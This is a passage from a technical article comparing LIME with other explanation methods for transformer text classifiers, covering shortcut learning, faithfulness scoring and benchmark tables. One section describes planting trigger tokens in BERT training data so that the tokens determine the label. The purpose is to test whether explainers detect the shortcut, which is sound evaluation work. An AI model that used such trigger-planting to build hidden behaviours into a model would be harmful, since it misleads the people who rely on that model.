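where $W_{ij}$ is the word's weight in the explanation of document $i$. Suppose "medication" has a weight of 0.10 in 80 reports, while "overdose" has a weight of 0.60 in five. "Medication" gets an overall importance of $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.8$ and "overdose" gets $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.7$, although "overdose" has six times the effect where it occurs.

Both rankings are valid. The first is useful for finding which words the classifier uses most often, and the second for finding which words can strongly affect a prediction. A chart showing each word's average weight when present and the number of documents containing it would serve both purposes.

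### When a keyword exposes a real defect

Repeated keywords sometimes reveal that a classifier has learned the wrong thing. In the newsgroup example, the support vector machine (not a transformer) relied on the header word "Posting". Ribeiro and colleagues found this word in 22% of the training documents, 99% of which were about atheism. The pattern was real, but it came from how the dataset was collected. Removing the headers didn't fully solve the problem, because the classifier then used the names of people who posted often.

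They also trained a classifier on a cleaned version of the data, with many of the words that would not generalise removed. It was less accurate than the original classifier on held-out newsgroup posts (88.6% versus 94.0%) but more accurate on web pages from elsewhere (69.0% versus 57.3%). A researcher who looked only at the held-out posts would have chosen the classifier that generalised less well.

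In a further experiment, crowd workers with no machine learning training used LIME's explanations to mark words for removal. The retrained classifiers did better on the outside web pages. This works well for words like "Posting", which look out of place, but a class-name word looks sensible, so people may not question it even when the classifier misuses it.

Longformer's results for Precedent 14 show how this can happen. Nearly all rulings that cite this precedent contain the phrase "acesso aos autos" (access to the case records). In the larger collection, 86.4% of the rulings that Longformer selected contained "autos", but only 41.7% of those also contained "acesso". Tinarrage and colleagues conclude that Longformer had failed to learn the combination. Both words were in LIME's list for this precedent, and both look like good evidence to a reader who doesn't know that Longformer often selects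 rulings containing only one of them.

Some film reviews contain an even more literal kind of class name, a rating such as "3 out of 10" that in effect states the label. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier findings that BERT sentiment classifiers largely ignore the rest of a review when it includes such a rating. A classifier that relies on ratings can do well on a test set full of them and then fail on reviews without one.

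### Masking the name and retraining without it

The quickest test is to mask the class-name words in the test documents, along with related forms such as "lab" and "laboratory", and measure how the accuracy and the probabilities change. The masking should use the tokenizer's own mask token. Masking can also disturb a transformer for reasons unrelated to the word, so the test needs a control that masks the same number of other words in the same documents.

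If the accuracy stays the same but the average probability drops from 0.98 to 0.85, the classifier uses the name but can reach the same answer from other evidence. If neither changes, LIME may have given the name a large weight because of its effect in copies with so many words removed that little other evidence remained.

Retraining without the name tests only whether a classifier can learn the task from other evidence. The Supreme Court study in effect did this for the most literal class names by masking every citation, and Longformer still achieved F1 scores between 94.6 and 98.8. Masking "handcuffs" and the other defining words as well would be a harder test. But a good result wouldn't show that the original classifier had ignored those words, because the retrained one may have learned to use others.

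It also helps to explain documents that lack the class's name, since LIME can't highlight a word that isn't there. Good candidates are the handcuff rulings that Longformer found and the keyword search missed, and the 17 hospital reports that the classifier got right even though the reviewers saw no relevant word. If LIME highlights sensible evidence there, the classifier has probably learned more than a keyword. If it highlights "our", "handle" and "or", as it did for one correctly classified equipment report, either the explanation or the classifier may be at fault.

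### Planting a shortcut to test LIME

None of these checks shows whether LIME would find a keyword that the classifier definitely uses. Explanation methods can disagree about the same word. In one film review classified by BERT, LIME gave "eastwood" the lowest score of any token, one gradient method gave it the highest, and Integrated Gradients put it in the middle. A developer couldn't tell from these explanations whether the classifier associates certain names with a label.

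Bastings and colleagues get around this by planting a shortcut, a simple clue that gives away the label. They copy some of the training texts, insert special tokens that occur nowhere else in the data, and set the labels according to the tokens. Adding these copies makes the dataset 20% larger. They then train one classifier on the enlarged dataset and another on the original, and test both on new texts that all contain the shortcut.

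The first classifier should score close to 100% and the second should do no better than chance. Across three datasets and three kinds of shortcut, BERT averaged 99.91% after training with the shortcuts and 50% without them. Its accuracy on ordinary texts fell by no more than 0.6 points on average. The researchers therefore knew which tokens mattered most to the classifier. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that this can't be learned from words that people have marked as important.

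The simplest shortcut is a single token that determines the label. In the second kind, the token affects the label only if another token is also present. In the third, the order of two tokens determines the label. Bastings and colleagues score each explanation method by how many of the planted tokens appear at the top of its ranking, and by how far down the ranking they all appear.

The comparison included gradient methods and several versions of LIME, which deleted tokens or replaced them with placeholders. Some of the most popular configurations did badly even on simple shortcuts, while a method often considered too simple did remarkably well on BERT. Minor settings also made a large difference, so a good result for one version of a method is weak evidence about another.

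Even if LIME scored perfectly, a reader might be unable to work out the rule from its list. Suppose a classifier gives a review a probability of 0.50, and adding two planted tokens in the right order raises it to 1. With many copies and the default kernel, LIME gives each token a weight of about 0.3. Reversing the order makes the classifier predict the other class, but LIME explains that prediction with the same two tokens and the same weights, so the user learns that the tokens matter but not that their order does.

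A planted token is also an unusually strong clue. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) varies the shortcut's strength and uses SHAP to explain BERT's ratings of Yelp reviews. When the strength fell from 1 to 0.8, the average SHAP value of a single planted word for the highest rating fell from 1.58 to 0.53. Repeating this experiment with LIME would show how weak a clue can become before LIME can no longer detect it because of sampling noise. In practice, that matters more than whether LIME can find a perfect clue.

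Tests with planted shortcuts can also reveal real ones. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) compares LIME with Integrated Gradients and with HTA, a method that examines the network's internals. One negative film review without the planted shortcut ends with "Rating: 4/10", and HTA gave its highest score, 0.869, to "10". The rating is the same kind of clue that Bastings and colleagues describe. In another review without the planted shortcut, LIME's top token was "then", while HTA's was "bless". These are single examples, so they can't show which method is better.

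To test whether LIME would reveal a classifier's reliance on a class name, a researcher can plant an invented word in documents of the usual length and run LIME with the usual number of copies. If LIME misses the planted word in long documents, the absence of the real class name from LIME's lists is no evidence that the classifier ignores the name.

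## Do other explanation methods avoid these faults?

Each widely used alternative to LIME avoids some of its faults, but not all of them. SHAP, like LIME, removes words from the text. Integrated gradients and attention weights require access to the network's internals, and Anchors can take far longer to run. Which method looks best depends on how researchers score explanations.

### Scoring an explanation

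An explanation is plausible if it highlights the words that people marked as reasons for the label. Researchers usually measure this with F1 or AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve), which rises as the marked words move up the ranking. To test faithfulness, they usually remove the highest-ranked words and record how much the prediction changes.

A plausible explanation isn't necessarily faithful, and people can miss words that matter to the classifier. In *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision*, Mylonas, Mollas and Tsoumakas (2022) describe a hateful post in which the annotators didn't mark the two words just before "strong", although removing them lowered the classifier's probability.

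Removal tests have the same problem as LIME, since they run the classifier on off-distribution text. In one of Mylonas and colleagues' examples, deleting "is" raised the attention from "metric" to "amazing" from 0.07 to 0.12. Replacing "is" with the tokenizer's unknown-word token kept the other words in place and raised it only to 0.08. They therefore use this token in their own faithfulness score, which for a text of $S$ tokens is

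$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S}\frac{v_i}{r_i}$$

where $r_i$ is the token's rank in the explanation, ignoring sign. If the explanation gives token $i$ a positive weight, $v_i$ is how far the probability falls when the unknown-word token replaces it. If the weight is negative, $v_i$ is how far the probability rises. A weight of zero earns a penalty equal to the size of the change.

An explanation can get the highest possible score by listing these single-token changes in order of size. The score therefore favours methods that test one word at a time in an otherwise intact text. It can undervalue evidence that appears twice in a review, because removing either statement alone changes little.

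Methods can also rank differently on plausibility and faithfulness. Across many explanations of BERT, the correlation between this score and AUPRC was 0.96 for hateful posts but only 0.51 for film reviews.

### SHAP, integrated gradients, attention and Anchors

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) scores each word by its Shapley value, a quantity from game theory. Karimi and Rezaeian (2026), in *Explainability in transformer-based models*, give the formula:

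$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ words and $v(S)$ is the output when only the words in $S$ remain. The formula amounts to adding the words back in every possible order and averaging how much word $i$ changes the output.

For "great cast, great waste", with the same invented outputs as before, SHAP gives "great" 0.31, "cast" −0.01 and "waste" −0.60. LIME's weights were 0.31, 0.06 and −0.58. SHAP's scores add up to exactly −0.30, which is the output for the full review (0.20) minus the output with no words (0.50). LIME's surrogate predicted 0.39 for the full review instead of 0.20.

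SHAP still gives each word only one number. If a classifier needs all five words of a phrase, each gets a fifth of the effect, so a top-k list can include only part of the phrase, as LIME's can. A text of $n$ words has $2^n$ subsets, far too many to try for a long text, so SHAP samples them and its scores contain sampling noise. SHAP also explains only one class at a time. If it deletes words instead of masking them, it can give credit to words past the length limit.

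Integrated gradients leaves every word in place. It starts from an uninformative baseline $x'$, such as a text with only its start and end markers, and moves in small steps to the vectors of the real text $x$. At each step it computes the gradient, which measures how much the output responds to a tiny change in each input. The score of input $i$ is

$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + a(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,da$$

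and a token's score is the sum over the numbers in its vector. Averaging along the path helps with saturation, where the gradient at the text itself can be almost zero. No words move across the length limit, and a few dozen steps are often enough. The points along the path don't correspond to real words, though, so the classifier still processes unfamiliar inputs. Integrated gradients also scores tokens separately, so it can scatter a phrase, and it explains one class at a time.

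Attention weights need no extra model runs, because the network computes them anyway. The usual explanation averages them over all layers and heads, which are the parallel attention calculations within a layer, and shows how strongly the special token at the start of the text attends to each of the others. This avoids sampling noise and shifts at the length limit, but it still produces one score per token. The scores are never negative and are the same for every class, so they can't show whether "dreadful" counted for or against a prediction.

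*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) summarises a long dispute over whether attention explains a model's predictions. In 2019, Jain and Wallace argued that it doesn't, because attention weights correlated poorly with other measures of importance and researchers could change them without the expected change in the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that altering a trained network's attention weights is a poor test, because the rest of the network learned to work with the original ones.

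Anchors returns a rule, a set of words that usually preserves the prediction when other words are replaced. Lopardo and Garreau explain that it tests a candidate rule by keeping the rule's words and giving each remaining word a 50% chance of being replaced by a placeholder. The rule qualifies if the predicted class stays the same at least 95% of the time, and Anchors looks for the shortest rule that qualifies.

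An Anchors rule can contain "not" and "bad" together, so it can show a combination that LIME's surrogate can't. But repeating a word can remove it from the rule. Suppose a classifier calls a review positive if it contains both "very" and "good". When "very" appears four times, at least one copy remains 93.75% of the time, so "good" alone fails the 95% test. With five copies, this rises to 96.9%, so "good" alone passes and "very" drops out of the explanation. Lopardo and Garreau observed this change between four and five copies.

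Anchors was also slow in their tests, averaging 34 seconds on film reviews with simple classifiers, while LIME averaged 0.7 seconds. Anchors records only whether the predicted class changed, so it treats probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 alike.

| Method | Can show a combination of words? | Runs of the classifier | Can length-limit shifts affect it? | Explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | No | 5,000 by default | Yes, if it deletes words | Any one class |
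| SHAP | No | Often thousands | Yes, if it deletes words | Any one class |
| Integrated gradients | No | Often dozens, with gradients | No | Any one class |
| Attention weights | No | One | No | No particular class |
| Anchors | Yes | Varies widely | Yes, if the placeholder changes the text's length | The predicted class |

### Why methods disagree about a word's sign

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau work out what attention, gradients and LIME compute for the same small classifier. It has a single layer of attention followed by a linear layer $W$. With one head, its output is

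$$f = \sum_t \alpha_t W v_t$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the attention from the start token to token $t$ and $v_t$ is the token's value vector. The number $Wv_t$ shows which class the token favours and how strongly. An attention explanation reports only $\alpha_t$, so it ignores $W$ altogether. If $Wv_t$ is zero, the token makes no direct contribution to the sum, but its attention weight can still be large.

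For a word that occurs once, LIME's weight is approximately proportional to

$$W(\alpha_t v_t - \alpha^h_t v^h_t)$$

where $h$ marks the placeholder that replaces the word. LIME therefore compares the word's contribution with the placeholder's.

A common gradient explanation multiplies each token's gradient by its input vector. With $q$ for the start token's query, $k_t$ for the key of token $t$ and $m$ for the length of a key, their result for the gradient gives

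$$\alpha_t W v_t + \alpha_t W(v_t - \bar v)\,\frac{q \cdot k_t}{\sqrt{m}}, \qquad \bar v = \sum_s \alpha_s v_s$$

The second term reflects how changing the token would shift attention between it and the rest of the text.

Suppose a text has eight tokens, the placeholder would get attention of 0.20, and its $Wv$ is 0.5. Five tokens have attention of 0.05 each and a $Wv$ of zero. The other three, with invented values, are:

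| Word | Attention | $Wv$ | LIME, up to a constant | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| questionable | 0.40 | −2.0 | −0.90 | −2.09 |
| popular | 0.30 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 1.08 |
| are | 0.05 | 1.0 | −0.05 | 0.05 |

(The gradient column assumes that $q \cdot k_t/\sqrt{m}$ is zero for "are", which fixes its value for the other words.)

Attention gives "questionable", "popular" and "are" positive scores. LIME and the gradient agree on "questionable" and "popular" but disagree on the sign of "are". The word "are" pushes the output slightly towards the positive class, but the placeholder pushes it further, so replacing "are" raises the output and LIME gives the word a negative weight. With a neutral placeholder, the weight would be positive.

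The methods disagreed in a similar way on a real example, the sentence "attention based explanations are popular but questionable". All of them gave "questionable" a high score, but the attention explanations ranked "popular" highest. Only LIME and gradient times input showed a negative contribution.

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau conclude that gradients and LIME give more useful insights than attention weights alone. Their proof supports this for a one-layer network without BERT's additional non-linear steps. It also assumes a long text without repeated words, although its formula closely matched LIME's weights on a 99-token review with some repeated words.

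### How LIME has fared in comparisons

Thorne, Christodoulopoulos and colleagues (2019) found in *Generating Token-Level Explanations for Natural Language Inference* that LIME agreed with people better than attention or Anchors did. They used e-SNLI, where each example pairs a premise with a hypothesis. Their classifier was an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads words in order, with attention between the two sentences. They ran LIME on one sentence at a time and left the other intact.

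| Method | F1, premise | F1, hypothesis | Seconds per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 53.7 | 61.6 | 64 |
| Anchors | 27.1 | 58.0 | 10 |
| Attention | 19.6 | 39.9 | 0.01 |
| Attention, with extra training terms | 22.2 | 57.8 | not reported |

Ordinary attention did worse than highlighting every word, which would give an F1 of about 31 for the premise and 52 for the hypothesis. The extra training terms encouraged the network to concentrate its attention on a few words. They brought attention's F1 for the hypothesis close to that of Anchors, although the training data didn't include which words people had marked. The study measured only plausibility, so LIME's lead doesn't show that it was more faithful.

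Results on transformers are more mixed. Mylonas and colleagues compared explanations of BERT on five datasets with human annotations. These are the AUPRC scores.

| Texts | Average tokens | LIME | Integrated gradients | Average attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short texts labelled for style and emotion | 18.5 | 0.506 | 0.366 | 0.399 |
| Hateful and normal posts | 23.9 | 0.296 | 0.391 | 0.366 |
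| Sentence pairs (e-SNLI) | 24.4 | 0.477 | 0.446 | 0.411 |
| Cancer research abstracts | 244 | 0.367 | 0.646 | 0.554 |
| Film reviews | 388 | 0.139 | 0.169 | 0.176 |

LIME beats both alternatives on two of the three collections of short texts, and does so again with DistilBERT. It also beats them on those two collections when measured by Mylonas and colleagues' faithfulness score.

LIME's poor results on the longer texts are weak evidence of how it performs at its default settings, because Mylonas and colleagues gave it only 200 copies per text, which is less than the average number of tokens in a text. Too few copies can't explain its results on the hateful posts, where it had 2,000 copies of texts with about 24 tokens and still came last. It also took 38 seconds per post there, compared with 0.4 seconds for integrated gradients.

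Mylonas and colleagues' own method, Optimus, tries many ways of turning attention into an explanation and looks for the best one. It can average or multiply the heads and layers, or select just one, and it has four ways of converting the result into token scores. For BERT this gives 784 combinations, and Optimus picks the one with the highest faithfulness score for each text. It scored highest on faithfulness, as expected given how it chooses, but it also had a better average rank on AUPRC than LIME or integrated gradients. On the film reviews the search took 132 seconds per text, about five times as long as LIME with 200 copies.

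A comparison on offensive language shows how much the classifier's training can affect LIME's results. Ravikiran and Chakravarthi (2022), in *Zero-shot Code-Mixed Offensive Span Identification through Rationale Extraction*, trained transformers on YouTube comments that mix Tamil and English, then used LIME and integrated gradients to find the offensive passages. LIME made 5,000 masked copies per comment, and integrated gradients took 50 steps. The table gives character-level F1 scores for BERT.

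| Method and training labels | Under 30 characters | 30 to 50 | Over 50 | All comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, offensive or not | 47.0 | 32.5 | 23.3 | 26.4 |
| Integrated gradients, offensive or not | 45.8 | 50.6 | 42.5 | 44.8 |
| LIME, position of offensive words | 45.7 | 57.2 | 42.7 | 47.1 |

With ordinary labels, LIME did worse than marking half the characters at random, which scored 39.8. Its F1 fell sharply as comments got longer, even though all the comments were short enough that 5,000 copies should be plenty. Ravikiran and Chakravarthi suggest that the surrogate was too weak or that random masking diluted the scores. Dilution is plausible because some marked passages were long phrases.

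The classifier in the last row was trained with labels that marked whether the offensive words were at the start, middle or end of the text. The training data was also artificially expanded, but the extra data alone left LIME's F1 at 25.0. Adding the new labels raised it by 22 points without any change to LIME, so some of LIME's apparent failure came from how the classifier had learned the task.

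The scores for integrated gradients should be read with caution. BERT's scores are identical in all three training set-ups, which is very unlikely for classifiers trained separately. Both methods also marked every word scoring above −0.01, so a neutral word could count as offensive.

Integrated gradients also scored higher than LIME in the LIME-LLM experiments of 2026, but LIME's scores there look unreliable. These comparisons support using LIME as one reasonable method for short texts. Anyone with access to the network can also check LIME's explanations against integrated gradients, which takes little compute.

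### Explanations without altered copies

Two newer methods avoid making altered copies of the text for each explanation by training a separate network in advance. *PLEX* (Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva, 2025) trains a small network to predict the scores that LIME or SHAP would give. For each word, the network transforms the classifier's internal vectors for that word and for the start token. The word's score is the cosine of the angle between the two transformed vectors.

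PLEX needs access to the classifier's internal vectors and a new scoring network for every classifier. The researchers used 400 training sentences per class. For each of four tasks, generating the LIME scores took about an hour (three hours for SHAP), and training took about six hours.

Once trained, PLEX explained a short sentence in 0.52 seconds, while LIME with 256 copies took 5.67 seconds. At those speeds, PLEX would have to explain about 4,900 short sentences before the time saved matched its seven hours of preparation. It would need far fewer if LIME used 5,000 copies.

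Rahulamathavan and colleagues report more than 92% agreement between PLEX and both LIME and SHAP, but agreement on the most important words was lower. In emotion classification, PLEX and LIME chose the same top word nearly 80% of the time, but their top-three lists overlapped by only about 50%. Removing the one to four words that PLEX ranked highest reduced accuracy about as much as removing those ranked highest by the methods it imitates.

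PLEX may smooth out some of LIME's sampling noise, because random errors in thousands of training scores can partly cancel. But it will learn any systematic errors in LIME's scores, such as splitting phrases or giving weight to words because of broken grammar. PLEX avoids new shifts at the length limit because it processes only the original text, but the LIME scores it trains on could already contain errors from such shifts.

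In *What You Read is What You Classify*, Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026) train a network to produce a mask for each class rather than to imitate LIME. The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for every token, and the token's vector is multiplied by that value before the classifier processes it. A value of 0.25 shrinks the vector to a quarter of its length without changing its direction.

Training rewards masks that preserve the correct prediction and leave the classifier uncertain when given only the hidden text. It penalises masks that reveal too much or whose neighbouring values differ. This last penalty produces continuous passages, which addresses LIME's problem of scattered words, but it would also favour continuous passages if the classifier had used scattered clues.

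The experiment used DNA sequences instead of ordinary text. A transformer classified sequences of about 250 tokens at three biological levels, from four broad groups down to 1,878 genera.

| Input to the classifier | Accuracy, broad group | Accuracy, genus |
|---|---|---|
| Full sequence | 99.1% | 71.7% |
| Masked sequence | 98.4% | 69.9% |
| Only what the mask hid | 46.7% | 5.7% |
| Mask rounded to 0 or 1 | 76.4% | 40.9% |

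The masks clearly separate more useful tokens from less useful ones. But about two-thirds of the mask values are above 0.5, so the explanation highlights most of the sequence. Accuracy also falls sharply when rounding removes the tokens with low mask values, so highlighting only the remaining tokens leaves out evidence the classifier uses.

Training the mask network took 15 hours and 40 minutes on 239,391 sequences. Explaining 103,638 test sequences then took 20 minutes, while LIME, at 26 seconds per sequence, would have needed about a month for each biological level. Berman and colleagues compare their explanations with LIME's on only one example, so the speed advantage is much better established than any advantage in quality. Their method also needs access to the classifier's vectors and gradients, and its shrunken vectors may be off-distribution too.

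### What the variants of LIME repair

Many researchers have instead tried to repair LIME. The survey by Knab and colleagues lists 48 variants and related methods and sorts them by the problems they address, with some listed under more than one problem.

| Problem | Variants |
|---|---|
| The surrogate doesn't match the classifier | 23 |
| Explanations change between runs or after small edits | 20 |
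| People find the explanation hard to interpret | 13 |
| The copies are not local enough | 11 |
| Explanations take too long | 3 |

Several variants of LIME address faults that matter for transformers. OptiLIME chooses the kernel width automatically, BayLIME can use prior knowledge to stabilise the weights, and MeLIME generates more realistic copies. These changes can conflict. For example, Knab and colleagues note that making explanations more local can make them slower.

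Only two of the 48 variants are specifically for text. SS-LIME replaces words with similar ones, so it shares the strengths and weaknesses of infilling. AttentionLIME uses attention weights to narrow the search, which saves time but could overlook important words that have low attention weights. Another nine reportedly work on text, tables and images, but Knab and colleagues could not confirm every claim because some variants have no public code.

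Many image and audio variants group pixels or sounds into meaningful segments, but neither text variant groups words into phrases. The survey has no category for errors at the length limit or for a researcher's choice of documents.

About half of the methods in the survey have no public code, and many papers compare their variant only with ordinary LIME. A user can therefore learn that several variants improve on it in some respect, but not which works best on a transformer.
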